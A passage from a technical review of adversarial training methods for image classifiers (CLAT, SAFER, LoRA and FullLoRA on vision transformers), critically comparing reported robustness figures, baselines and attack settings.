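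The difference in architecture is unlikely to explain this. In *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023), an ordinary ResNet-18 trained with only a one-step attack and adaptive weight averaging reached 46.6% under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy was 79.4%, 4.5 points below CLAT's, so part of the difference in robustness reflects a different trade-off with clean accuracy. But the early-stopped PreAct network was 7.7 points more robust than Gopal and colleagues' baseline, with slightly higher clean accuracy (82.5%).

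The attack limit makes the gap larger. Gopal and colleagues use 0.03, or 7.65/255, instead of the usual 8/255. This slightly weaker attack should give their networks higher scores than the usual test would.

The low figure also fits poorly with the same network's PGD accuracy of 53.63%. Accuracy under the two attacks differs by 13.2 points for ResNet-18 but only 3.9 for WideResNet-34-10. A 13-point gap would normally mean that PGD misses many damaging perturbations, or that the two results come from different networks.

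The second explanation is plausible, because the clean and PGD baselines for ResNet-18 and WideResNet-34-10 match those of Zhu and colleagues to two decimal places, as do the TRADES results for ResNet-18. Separate training runs would almost never agree that closely, so Gopal and colleagues probably took these figures from the RiFT paper. In another comparison, they leave entries blank where the original work did not report them, which suggests that they used published baselines there too.

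Zhu and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the highest robust test accuracy, so CLAT's PGD gain over the borrowed figures is not just a comparison with an overfitted network. But they attacked with a limit of 8/255. ResNet-18 loses 27.8 points between clean images and that limit, or about 3.5 points per 1/255. If accuracy falls roughly in a straight line, testing the baseline at CLAT's weaker limit would raise its accuracy by about 1.2 points. That would cut CLAT's PGD gain from 1.7 points to about 0.5 on ResNet-18 and, by the same calculation, to about 0.3 on WideResNet-34-10.

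The AutoAttack gains do not have this problem if Gopal and colleagues ran those baselines themselves, but the absolute figures are still hard to reconcile with other work:

- On WideResNet-34-10, CLAT's 52.88% is half a point below the 53.42% that Gowda and colleagues list for standard training at its best checkpoint. CLAT does have 3.1 points more clean accuracy, so it may offer a better balance.
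- Gopal and colleagues label their WideResNet-70-16 baseline with a citation to *Robust Principles* (2023), which reports 66.33% under AutoAttack for its version of that network. Their baseline is 54.32%, and CLAT raises it to 57.64%.
- The WideResNet-34-10 baseline scores 40.12% under FAB but 51.50% under AutoAttack. Because AutoAttack includes a version of FAB, its score should normally be the lower of the two. The separate FAB test may have used stronger settings.

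CLAT's improvement is similar across six architectures, so a single weak baseline is less likely to explain all of it. Gopal and colleagues also say they ran each experiment at least ten times and reported the lowest robust accuracy. Even so, a fair comparison requires starting both methods from the same epoch-50 weights, testing them against the same attack, and reporting the best and last checkpoints for each.

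### Long runs and early stopping

Gopal and colleagues say that all their main tables give early-stopped performance, by which they mean performance at epoch 100. However, the baseline, ordinary adversarial training, may already have passed its peak by then. In their WideResNet-34-10 plots, it levels off between epochs 80 and 100 and then declines, and they also describe a decline towards the end of a 100-epoch run.

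They also trained WideResNet-34-10 for 150 epochs, lowering the learning rate gradually to zero. Ordinary adversarial training lost accuracy on both clean and perturbed images late in the run, while CLAT remained stable and reached higher peak and final accuracy. To test whether a lower learning rate might explain CLAT's advantage, they cut the rate tenfold at epoch 70. The cut helped ordinary training for a while but did not stop the later decline, and CLAT still finished ahead.

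These curves are stronger evidence against robust overfitting than the main results, because they show what happens after the peak. The higher peak also matters, since early stopping alone could have prevented the decline. But the curves cover one architecture and use only PGD. None shows random or fixed layers over 150 epochs, so they cannot separate the effect of changing the selected layers from that of the new loss.

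Gopal and colleagues also report gains from combining CLAT with methods that already reduce overfitting. With weight averaging, PGD accuracy on a PreAct ResNet-18 rose from 58.3% to 60.8%. On a WideResNet-70-16 trained with synthetic images, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 70.7% to 72.3%. This second gain would suggest that CLAT does more than prevent the decline caused by overfitting. But the baseline is a published figure and CLAT was tested against a weaker attack, so the difference in attack limits could account for more than half of the gain.

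### Starting from clean or random weights

Most of CLAT's results depend on starting from a network that is already robust. When Gopal and colleagues applied it to publicly available models trained only on clean data, ResNet-18 reached 34.5% robust accuracy and 76.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 55.4% and 83.9% from a robust start. WideResNet-34-10 reached 40.1% robust accuracy and 81.8% clean accuracy. Training a few layers at a time made these networks partly robust, but it did not match full-parameter adversarial training or preserve high clean accuracy.

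Starting from random weights was slower still, but on WideResNet-34-10 CLAT eventually overtook ordinary adversarial training. This is surprising because a network with only two trainable layers at a time should benefit from useful features in its frozen layers, which clean training should have provided. The clean-trained models may have had fewer epochs of CLAT or been poorly suited to CIFAR-10's small images. Gopal and colleagues suggest that differences in criticality emerge during adversarial training, which would make the index unreliable at the start of a run.

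The CLAT paper also predicts that feature weakness will be a less precise measure in vision transformers, which mix several types of layer. For those networks it proposes measuring the curvature of each layer's response to a perturbation, but it leaves the experiments to future work.

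## SAFER: fine-tuning the sharpest layers of vision transformers

CLAT scores a layer by comparing its output with the previous layer's, which is harder in a vision transformer because layers of different types alternate. Gopal and three fellow CLAT researchers therefore proposed a new selection rule in *SAFER*. The method selects the layers where a small change to the weights could raise the adversarial loss most, freezes the rest, and trains the selected layers to be less sensitive to such changes.

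Under AutoAttack, SAFER typically scores four or five points higher than full-parameter adversarial training. The paper also reports gains of around 20 points, but these come mostly from comparisons with baselines that had barely trained, or from a PGD attack that missed many damaging perturbations. The experiments support the choice of layers, but they don't include training the same layers with an ordinary optimiser, so the effect of freezing alone is unknown.

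### Sharpness and SAM

A network's loss is sharp if a small change to the weights can raise it a lot. For a training loss $L$ and weights $\theta$, the sharpness is

$$\gamma = \max_{\|\varepsilon\|_2 \le \rho} L(\theta + \varepsilon) - L(\theta)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the change to the weights and $\rho$ limits its length. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the loss on new data is very likely to be no more than the training loss, plus the sharpness, plus a term that grows with the size of the weights. They designed sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to lower the training loss and the sharpness together. Each update has two steps:

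1. Compute the gradient $g$ and move the weights temporarily to $\theta + \rho\, g / \|g\|_2$, which is roughly the worst point within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient at that point, go back to the original weights, and update them with the new gradient.

Suppose a layer has weights $(1.00, -0.50)$ and gradient $(0.3, 0.4)$, which has length 0.5. With $\rho = 0.05$, SAM moves the weights to $(1.03, -0.46)$. If the gradient there is $(0.5, 0.4)$ and the learning rate is 0.1, the update takes the original weights to $(0.95, -0.54)$. An ordinary update would take them to $(0.97, -0.54)$. SAM moves the first weight further because the loss gets steeper in that direction.

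### The layer score

SAFER applies the same idea to one layer at a time, using the adversarial loss. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of that loss for the weights $\theta_i$ of layer $i$. For a small change,

$$L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta_i + \varepsilon) \approx L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta_i) + \varepsilon^{\top} g_i$$

The last term is largest when $\varepsilon$ points in the direction of $g_i$ and has the full length $\rho$, which makes it $\rho\,\|g_i\|_2$. Since $\rho$ is the same for every layer, it doesn't affect the ranking, and the score becomes the length of the gradient, added up over a batch of images:

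$$\gamma_i \propto \sum_x \|g_i(x)\|_2$$

This takes one backward pass, but it measures the slope of the loss instead of its curvature. Where every gradient is zero, the score is zero, no matter how steeply the loss rises on either side. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) instead measures second-order curvature, block by block, in the vision transformers of CLIP, a model that relates images to text.

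The formula adds up the lengths of the individual images' gradients, so gradients that point in opposite directions don't cancel. An ordinary backward pass over a batch returns only the combined gradient, after any such cancelling has happened. *SAFER* mentions a single backward pass but does not say how the method separates the images' gradients.

The score favours layers with more weights. If a layer has $n$ weights with gradients of typical size $r$, its gradient has length $r\sqrt{n}$. A layer with 16 weights and gradients of 0.15 would score 0.6, which is higher than the 0.5 of the two-weight layer above, although each of its gradients is smaller. In a standard transformer block, each of the two MLP matrices has four times as many weights as the attention output matrix, so it would score twice as high if the gradients per weight were equally large. RiFT's limit grows with the length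 of a layer's weight vector, whereas SAFER allows every layer a change of the same length. Dividing the score by $\sqrt{n}$ would test how much layer size matters, but the paper reports no such comparison.

Layer size cannot explain the whole ranking. *SAFER*'s supplement lists the five sharpest layers of three adversarially trained models, and these lists differ between models but barely change between datasets. DeiT-Ti has the same five layers in the same order on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. ViT-S and Swin-B each keep four of the five, while the other changes from layer 14 to 15 in ViT-S and from 15 to 16 in Swin-B. The supplement suggests that some layers have structural properties that make them prone to overfitting, though a preference for large layers would also give similar rankings on every dataset. However, DeiT-Ti and ViT-S both have 12 blocks and 36 layers to choose from, and their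 lists have no layer in common, so something besides the layout must affect the score.

A high sharpness score does not prove that a layer is overfitting. Foret and colleagues' theorem puts an upper limit on the loss on new data, so high sharpness allows a large gap between training and test loss but does not imply one. The theorem also applies to all the weights together, rather than to a single layer.

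### The procedure

The main experiments follow this schedule:

1. Train the network on clean images for fewer than ten epochs.
2. Train all its weights adversarially for 50 epochs, using a 20-step PGD attack.
3. Compute the layer scores on a batch of perturbed images and select about 5% of the layers, which means two of the 36 in DeiT-Ti and ViT-S.
4. Freeze the other layers and train the selected ones adversarially with SAM.
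5. Select layers again every ten epochs.

SAFER computes both of SAM's gradients on the same perturbed images, although SAM's temporary change to the weights could alter which perturbation is worst for an image. Reusing the images avoids running the attack twice, so the second gradient adds little time. An epoch on DeiT-Ti took 298 seconds with SAFER and 290 with ordinary adversarial training. Scoring the layers on 50 images took about seven seconds.

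### Results on ten transformers

Gopal and colleagues tested four families of transformer in tiny (Ti), small (S) and base (B) sizes. ViT is the basic design, and DeiT has the same architecture with a different training recipe. ConViT's attention starts with a bias towards nearby patches, as in a convolution, and Swin computes attention within small windows. Each arrow runs from ordinary adversarial training to SAFER on CIFAR-10:

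| Model | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 75.46% → 82.36% | 48.10% → 68.50% | 43.62% → 50.12% |
| DeiT-S | 81.43% → 86.01% | 51.88% → 70.26% | 47.10% → 51.58% |
| ViT-S | 79.59% → 83.40% | 50.86% → 68.89% | 46.37% → 50.12% |
| ViT-B | 83.16% → 86.12% | 52.98% → 71.95% | 49.06% → 53.51% |
| ConViT-Ti | 53.09% → 83.45% | 33.63% → 51.72% | 29.65% → 48.19% |
| ConViT-S | 54.03% → 87.34% | 34.61% → 56.55% | 30.60% → 50.00% |
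| ConViT-B | 61.54% → 88.91% | 38.77% → 56.21% | 34.21% → 51.51% |
| Swin-Ti | 79.34% → 84.15% | 47.95% → 50.99% | 45.98% → 49.01% |
| Swin-S | 79.34% → 86.52% | 48.53% → 52.00% | 44.88% → 50.10% |
| Swin-B | 83.36% → 86.78% | 50.19% → 53.65% | 46.89% → 52.00% |

On the other two datasets, the gains in percentage points were:

| Model | CIFAR-100: clean / PGD-20 / AutoAttack | Imagenette: clean / PGD-20 / AutoAttack |
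|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 9.3 / 12.2 / 10.2 | 11.9 / 12.4 / 14.1 |
| DeiT-S | 8.3 / 13.2 / 8.8 | 2.6 / 5.3 / 3.8 |
| ViT-S | 5.2 / 5.1 / 2.3 | 3.8 / 3.2 / 1.8 |
| ViT-B | 6.3 / 3.9 / 5.4 | 4.3 / 3.6 / 3.3 |
| ConViT-Ti | 18.7 / 8.1 / 8.4 | 28.7 / 28.9 / 30.4 |
| ConViT-S | 16.3 / 10.2 / 6.9 | 8.8 / 7.2 / 7.7 |
| ConViT-B | 16.7 / 3.7 / 4.5 | 4.0 / 8.8 / 4.2 |
| Swin-Ti | 3.7 / 3.0 / 3.4 | 2.5 / 2.7 / 0.9 |
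| Swin-S | 3.9 / 2.6 / 2.5 | 1.7 / 4.8 / 4.2 |
| Swin-B | 3.3 / 3.8 / 2.5 | 2.1 / 4.3 / 3.1 |

*SAFER* describes typical improvements of around 5% and peaks of up to 20%. The 5% figure fits the AutoAttack results, where the median gain was 5.2 points on CIFAR-10, 5.0 on CIFAR-100 and 4.0 on Imagenette. Gains of around 20 points occur in PGD-20 accuracy for DeiT and ViT on CIFAR-10, and in several of the ConViT results.

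The ConViT baselines had learned the task poorly, with clean accuracy of only 53% to 62% on CIFAR-10. Starting with a weaker training attack fixes this without freezing any layers. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) gradually increased the attack to full strength, which raised ConViT-B's accuracy under AutoAttack from 34.2% to 49.3%. By comparison, SAFER raised AutoAttack accuracy on the three ConViT models by only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

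### What PGD misses

For the four DeiT and ViT models trained with SAFER, CIFAR-10 accuracy was about 18 points higher under PGD-20 than under AutoAttack. With ordinary adversarial training, the gap was four or five points. PGD therefore fails to find many of the perturbations that fool the SAFER models. As an outside comparison, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, got 43.6% under PGD-20 from full-parameter adversarial training of ViT-B, against SAFER's 72.0%. (Their own method, SAFT, also selects by gradient size, but chooses single weights.)

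Gopal and colleagues give two reasons to trust the PGD results. Raising the number of attack steps from 20 to 100 lowered DeiT-Ti's accuracy by only half a point, but extra steps don't help if the gradient keeps pointing the attack in the wrong direction. They also report that perturbations made on one model did less damage to another than a direct attack did, as one would expect if direct attacks work properly. Their figures contradict this for ViT-S, which had 68.9% accuracy under direct PGD-20 but 64.2% to 68.5% against perturbations made on the three other models.

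SAFER's gains also appear smaller under other attacks. The supplement compares SAFER with SAM applied to the whole network on DeiT-Ti and ViT-S. SAFER was 14 to 17 points more accurate under PGD-20, but only 1.4 to 4.5 points more accurate under FAB, under an attack that moves pixels, and under one that alters individual pixels.

### Borrowed baselines and checkpoints

*SAFER* seems to take its figures for ordinary adversarial training from Mo and colleagues' paper. Of the 120 figures it lists for ordinary training and the warm-up on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, 112 match theirs exactly. Mo and colleagues trained for 40 epochs with a ten-step attack and blended training images together as extra augmentation. They tested at the usual limit of 8/255, while SAFER uses the same slightly weaker test as CLAT. By the same straight-line estimate, the weaker test adds about 1.5 points to SAFER's CIFAR-10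 scores, nearly half of its average lead of 3.2 points over the warm-up under AutoAttack.

*SAFER* does not state whether its main results come from the best or the last checkpoint. This may matter little for the baselines taken from Mo and colleagues, who first cut the learning rate at epoch 36 of 40, because robust overfitting usually begins after the first cut. SAFER's lead over these baselines is therefore probably not just due to their overfitting.

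The supplement includes a direct test of overfitting, which trains DeiT-Ti for 150 epochs with a learning rate that falls gradually to zero. Clean and robust accuracy declined late in the run when SAM was applied to the whole network, but both kept improving with SAFER, whether it began after 50 epochs of ordinary adversarial training or from scratch. Starting from scratch was much slower, as it was for CLAT. According to the supplement, early stopping can also limit overfitting, but SAFER avoids the need for it. The curves cover only one model and include no run with randomly chosen layers.

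### Separating layer choice from SAM

SAFER differs from ordinary adversarial training in both the layers it trains and the optimiser. This table gives clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Layers and optimiser | DeiT-Ti | ViT-S | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| all, ordinary | 75.46% / 43.62% | 79.59% / 46.37% | 83.36% / 46.89% |
| all, SAM | 77.12% / 45.12% | 80.11% / 48.11% | – |
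| sharpest, reselected, SAM (SAFER) | 82.36% / 50.12% | 83.40% / 50.12% | 86.78% / 52.00% |
| sharpest, fixed, SAM | 80.10% / 47.53% | 79.92% / 46.21% | 84.39% / 50.19% |
| random, changing, SAM | 79.15% / 45.38% | 80.19% / 46.19% | 81.73% / 44.38% |

Applying SAM to the whole network raised AutoAttack accuracy by 1.5 points on DeiT-Ti and 1.7 on ViT-S. Training only the sharpest layers added another 5.0 and 2.0 points. Across the six models with a whole-network SAM result, SAFER beat it by an average of 3.6 points. These comparisons are probably fairer than those with the borrowed baselines, because Gopal and colleagues presumably trained the SAM networks themselves. But they still contain errors. ConViT-S with SAM scored higher under AutoAttack (45.0%) than under PGD-20 (38.7%), although AutoAttack should be the harder test.

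Freezing most layers was not enough by itself. When the layers to train were chosen at random, AutoAttack accuracy was close to that of whole-network SAM on DeiT-Ti and 1.9 points lower on ViT-S. On Swin-B, it was 2.5 points below ordinary adversarial training. Training the sharpest layers gave accuracy 3.9 to 7.6 points higher than training random ones, which is good evidence for the selection rule. Part of that difference could come from training more weights, if the rule does favour large layers.

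Reselecting the layers also helped, by 1.8 to 3.9 points. The comparison used 20 epochs of fine-tuning, so the layers probably changed only once. Unlike CLAT, SAFER kept some of its advantage when the layers stayed fixed, and still beat ordinary training on two of the three models.

Varying the number of trained layers gave more evidence for freezing. Gopal and colleagues used SAM as the optimiser throughout and found that accuracy on DeiT-Ti and ViT-S peaked with two trained layers, then fell as they added more. The fall was steeper on ViT-S, whose layers are larger.

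The SAFER paper reports no run that trains the sharpest layers without SAM. Such a run might match SAFER, which would make SAM unnecessary, or it might overfit. A second useful control would apply SAM's temporary weight change only to the selected layers while training every layer. *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs* (2023) reports a similar experiment with a ViT-S trained on clean ImageNet images. Changing only the normalisation layers in SAM's first step gave SAM's usual improvement in robustness. Those layers have very few weights, so a score that grows with layer size could easily rank them too low to be selected.

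### CLAT and RiFT on transformers

*SAFER* also compares the three layer-selection methods under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Ordinary adversarial training | RiFT | CLAT | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 57.40% | 55.01% | 57.11% | 59.02% |
| ResNet-18 | 53.63% | 54.65% | 55.37% | 56.98% |
| DeiT-Ti | 48.10% | 44.32% | 46.29% | 68.50% |
| ViT-S | 50.86% | 45.93% | 46.12% | 68.89% |

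On the two transformers, RiFT scored 3.8 and 4.9 points below ordinary adversarial training, and CLAT scored 1.8 and 4.7 points below it. Gopal and colleagues conclude that selection rules based on features do not work in transformers, because attention, projection and other layers produce outputs on different scales. This explanation is plausible for CLAT's criticality index but less plausible for RiFT's score, which is based on the loss rather than features.

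The drop for RiFT is also far larger than the 0.1 points that Zhu and colleagues allow when they mix the old and new weights. Either the transformer experiments left out this step, or RiFT started from a less robust network than the baseline in the table. The second explanation is likely, because both transformer baselines match Mo and colleagues' figures. If so, CLAT may also have started from a less robust network, and neither method necessarily lowered the robustness of the network it fine-tuned.

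Layer choice cannot explain most of SAFER's lead either. With random layers, SAFER still scored 65.5% under PGD-20 on DeiT-Ti, 19 points above CLAT. Most of the difference must come from the loss, the optimiser or PGD's failure to find damaging perturbations. Training SAFER's layers with CLAT's loss, and CLAT's layers with SAFER's loss, would separate these causes, and AutoAttack would be a better test than PGD.

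Both older methods also appear to lower robustness in the WideResNet row, but that row probably contains an error. Its baseline is two points higher than the one Gopal and colleagues reported in the CLAT paper.

### SAFER with LoRA and DoRA

SAFER can also train added parameters in place of the original weights. Gopal and colleagues tried it with LoRA and with DoRA, which separates each weight matrix into a magnitude and a direction and applies a low-rank update to the direction. The table gives clean accuracy followed by PGD-20 accuracy on CIFAR-10:

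| Network and method | Ordinary optimiser | SAM | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti, LoRA | 57.01% / 40.23% | 71.45% / 51.45% | 78.12% / 63.50% |
| DeiT-Ti, DoRA | 59.65% / 42.86% | 73.30% / 53.82% | 80.18% / 65.55% |
| ViT-B, LoRA | 75.50% / 60.70% | 78.80% / 65.10% | 81.40% / 70.20% |
| ViT-B, DoRA | 76.80% / 61.50% | 80.90% / 66.10% | 81.99% / 71.30% |
| ViT-L, LoRA | 79.16% / 48.84% | 85.41% / 67.22% | 86.76% / 68.42% |
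| ViT-L, DoRA | 80.78% / 50.23% | 87.13% / 68.34% | 88.63% / 69.92% |

SAFER did best in every comparison, but its lead over SAM shrank from about 12 points of robust accuracy on DeiT-Ti to between one and two on ViT-L, the largest model. On ViT-L, SAM alone gave more than nine tenths of SAFER's improvement over the ordinary optimiser, so choosing layers added little. Gopal and colleagues did not test these models with AutoAttack, which had greatly reduced SAFER's apparent advantage in the main experiments.

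The ViT-B results are also hard to reconcile with the main ones. With the ordinary optimiser, LoRA reached 60.7% accuracy under PGD-20 on ViT-B, 7.7 points above full-parameter training, but on DeiT-Ti and ViT-L it was 6.6 to 7.9 points below full-parameter training.

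## Low-rank adapters on a frozen vision transformer

SAFER's experiments left it unclear whether LoRA can match full-parameter adversarial training, because LoRA did better on ViT-B but worse on DeiT-Ti and ViT-L. *FullLoRA* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on three vision transformers, all starting from standard pretrained weights. Its improved version of LoRA trains about 5% as many weights as full-parameter training on ViT-B, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is two points lower on average. It clearly raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two of the three networks, but clean accuracy hardly changed on four other datasets.

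### How LoRA works

A linear layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. LoRA freezes $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices beside it:

$$h = Wx + BAx, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}$$

Training changes only $A$ and $B$, which together form the adapter. The rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ and $k$. Some versions, including the one in *Hyper Adversarial Tuning for Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Pretrained Large Vision Models* (Lv, Cao and colleagues, 2024), also multiply $BAx$ by a constant that sets the adapter's influence.

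In ViT-B, each attention matrix is 768 by 768 and has 589,824 weights. At rank 32, $A$ and $B$ have $32 \times 768 = 24{,}576$ weights each, so the adapter has 49,152, a twelfth as many as the matrix. In Yuan and colleagues' plain LoRA runs, every transformer block has five adapters. Three are beside the query, key and value matrices, which determine how the image patches exchange information, and two are beside the larger matrices of the MLP that follows. The adapters in all 12 blocks have 4.72 million weights in total, compared with 85.15 million in the whole network.

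$B$ normally starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models through Low-Rank Adaptation* (2024) instead builds the starting values from clusters in $W$. After training, one can add $BA$ to $W$ and store a single matrix, so the final network is no slower than the original.

The low rank limits what an adapter can respond to. With rank 1 and $A = (1,\ 0.5)$, the input $(0.5,\ -1)$ gives $Ax = 0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, so the adapter adds nothing, whatever the values in $B$. A rank-32 adapter reduces a 768-number input to 32 numbers, so at least 736 independent directions of change in the input have no effect on those 32 numbers.

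### Starting without robustness

This limit is more serious when the frozen weights come from standard training. Yuan and colleagues' ViT-B trained this way had 98.65% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 0.00% under AutoAttack, so the adapters have to correct the way the frozen weights amplify perturbations.

Let $\sigma_j(W)$ be the $j$-th largest singular value of $W$. The largest one is the most by which $W$ can stretch any input, and the later ones give the stretch in further, perpendicular directions. For every possible $A$ and $B$,

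$$\sigma_1(W + BA) \;\ge\; \sigma_{r+1}(W)$$

A rank-32 adapter therefore can't reduce a layer's maximum amplification below the 33rd singular value of the layer's frozen matrix. This limit shows why a network that is fragile in many directions is harder to repair with a low-rank update. Adapters in other layers may compensate, though, so the inequality doesn't prove that LoRA must do worse than full-parameter training.

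In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) adversarially trained ViT-B and Swin-B on CIFAR-10 and on Caltech256, a dataset of photographed objects, to test how much the pretrained weights matter. With standard pretrained weights, full-parameter training beat LoRA and four other methods that update few parameters, none of which exceeded 20% accuracy under PGD on Caltech256. With robust pretrained weights, LoRA on ViT-B averaged 50.7% over the two datasets, compared with 44.2% for full-parameter training. LoRA's shortfall therefore depends on whether the frozen weights are already robust.

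### The added layer normalisation

Yuan and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to weights that ordinary LoRA does not train. They trained ViT-B on clean images and again on perturbed ones, and compared the average size of each kind of parameter in the two networks. The largest differences were in layer normalisation, which standardises the features of each patch, then multiplies them by a learned scale and adds a learned offset, both of which LoRA freezes.

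Their LNLoRA module adds a new, trainable layer normalisation inside the adapter:

$$h = Wx + BA\left(\alpha \odot \frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \beta\right)$$

Here $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the features in $x$, $\alpha$ is the new scale, and $\beta$ is the new offset. Because $\sigma(x)$ changes with the input, the adapter can no longer be merged into $W$, though Yuan and colleagues found the overhead negligible.

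The new scale and offset add less flexibility than they appear to. An ordinary adapter could absorb $\alpha$ into $A$, and $\beta$ only adds a constant vector to the output. The inputs to the query, key and value matrices and to the first MLP matrix come straight from a layer normalisation, so standardising them again changes little. The module may help mainly by making $A$ and $B$ easier to train.

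It also leaves the original problem unsolved, since $Wx$ is still computed from features with the old scale and offset. Training the original layer normalisations alongside ordinary LoRA would be a more direct remedy. Yuan and colleagues did not try this combination, but they did train the normalisations alone, which gave 35.6% clean accuracy and 21.0% under AutoAttack. As further support, they report that LNLoRA ends closer than LoRA to the weights of the fully trained network. However, they measured that distance after merging the new normalisation into the old one, which is not how the trained network uses it.

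### Placement and rank

FullLoRA uses LNLoRA modules in the attention and MLP layers, and also in the patch embedding (the first layer, which turns pixels into features) and the classifier. Yuan and colleagues added these changes one at a time to ViT-B on CIFAR-10, with rank 32:

| Trained weights | Millions | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 85.15 | 82.83% | 52.85% | 48.26% |
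| LoRA in attention and MLP | 4.72 | 84.11% | 49.96% | 45.13% |
| with classifier | 4.74 | 84.36% | 50.31% | 45.59% |
| with patch embedding | 4.74 | 84.21% | 50.49% | 45.67% |
| with both | 4.77 | 85.55% | 50.83% | 46.26% |
| with both and layer normalisation (FullLoRA) | 4.85 | 87.12% | 51.38% | 46.94% |

FullLoRA gains 1.8 points over LoRA under AutoAttack, 1.1 from placement and 0.7 from layer normalisation. For clean accuracy, the two contribute nearly equally.

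The gain from adapting the patch embedding fits Bakiskan and colleagues' finding that early layers matter most for robustness, although half a point is a small effect. Low rank is of little use in the patch embedding and the classifier. A rank-32 adapter for a ten-class classifier has 24,896 weights, over three times as many as training the classifier directly would involve.

Yuan and colleagues also varied FullLoRA's rank:

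| Rank | Trained weights, millions | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.27 | 84.52% | 49.26% | 45.10% |
| 16 | 2.46 | 85.93% | 50.33% | 45.82% |
| 32 | 4.85 | 87.12% | 51.38% | 46.94% |
| 64 | 9.62 | 86.82% | 51.50% | 47.12% |

At rank 8, FullLoRA was as robust under AutoAttack as plain LoRA at rank 32, with about a quarter of the trained weights. Doubling FullLoRA's rank from 32 to 64 gained only 0.2 points and left it 1.1 points behind full-parameter training, so rank may not be the main obstacle at that size. Another possible obstacle is that the attention output matrix in each block appears to have no adapter. The published parameter counts match adapters for only the other five matrices.

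### Against full-parameter training

The next table gives clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy. Most of the FullLoRA figures are averages of five runs.

| Network and dataset | Full-parameter | LoRA | FullLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 82.83% / 48.26% | 84.11% / 45.13% | 87.16% / 46.97% |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 79.94% / 46.22% | 78.31% / 41.37% | 78.97% / 44.95% |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 81.29% / 46.57% | 80.94% / 43.08% | 83.66% / 44.21% |
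| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | 61.02% / 27.49% | 63.91% / 22.53% | 61.23% / 25.80% |
| ViT-B, Tiny-ImageNet | 44.79% / 22.07% | 45.12% / 18.42% | 45.25% / 20.80% |
| ViT-B, Imagenette | 93.40% / 67.60% | 94.00% / 60.00% | 93.48% / 64.02% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 73.82% / 47.39% | 73.84% / 42.32% | 73.98% / 45.17% |

Full-parameter training was the most robust in every row. LoRA trailed it by 4.7 points on average, and FullLoRA closed more than half of that gap. The largest remaining gap, 3.6 points on Imagenette, is 18 images in a test set of 500.

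The baseline looks sound, since its CIFAR-10 accuracies on ViT-B and ViT-S are within a point of those Mo and colleagues reported. FullLoRA also ranked between LoRA and full-parameter training under ZOO, an attack that uses no gradients, so its lead over LoRA probably doesn't come from obscuring the gradients that gradient-based attacks use.

FullLoRA improves clean accuracy less consistently than the main CIFAR-10 result suggests. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by 4.3 points with ViT-B and 2.4 with Swin-B but fell by one point with ViT-S, and the gains on other datasets were below half a point. Even with ViT-B, FullLoRA loses some robustness. Yuan and colleagues did not tune the full-parameter baseline to the same clean accuracy, so it is unclear whether FullLoRA improves the trade-off between accuracy and robustness or only exchanges one for the other.

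Lv and colleagues also describe FullLoRA as less robust than full-parameter training. Their own method, HyperAT, uses a small network to generate separate adapters for several adversarial training losses, then averages the adapters. They report that HyperAT can be more robust than full-parameter training. But averaging weights can help without any freezing, so a fair full-parameter baseline would need the same averaging and mixture of losses.

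### Learning rate and training time

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison in their work on SAFT and did not reproduce the gain in clean accuracy. On ViT-B and CIFAR-10, LNLoRA reached 79.6% clean accuracy and 39.1% under AutoAttack, compared with 85.0% and 41.2% for full-parameter training. It beat ordinary LoRA by only 0.1 points in clean accuracy and 0.4 points under AutoAttack.

The learning rate may explain much of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues used 5 for the adapters and 0.1 for full-parameter training, while Wang and colleagues give a single rate of 0.04. A rate of 5 looks extreme, but an adapter's first step is much smaller than its learning rate suggests. If $G$ is the gradient for $W$ and $B$ starts at zero, one step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the layer by

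$$\Delta W = -\eta\, G A^{\top} A$$

With a common random initialization, $A^{\top}A$ averages $r/(3k)$ times the identity matrix, which is 1/72 of the identity for $r = 32$ and $k = 768$. A learning rate of 5 then acts on $W$ like a rate of about 0.07, close to the 0.1 for full-parameter training, while a rate of 0.04 acts like about 0.0006. Wang and colleagues' adapters may therefore have been badly undertrained, unless they also scaled up the adapters' output.

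The two groups also disagree about speed. On CIFAR-10, FullLoRA took 8.4 hours and full-parameter training took 11.2, a saving of 25%, although freezing should save less than a tenth. A likely reason is that simple attack code computes gradients for every trainable weight at each attack step and then discards them. Freezing removes this waste, but so would more careful attack code in the baseline. Wang and colleagues measured 1.63 seconds per training step for LoRA and 1.12 for full-parameter training, so in their code the extra matrix products took more time than freezing saved.

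### Adapters as security patches

Adapters are easy to store and distribute separately from the network. In *Elytra*, Neddo, Atindama and colleagues (2025) propose using them like software security patches. When someone discovers a new attack, the developer trains an adapter against it and leaves the original network frozen. They tested this on ViT-B and Swin-B models they had trained to recognise 21 kinds of traffic sign.

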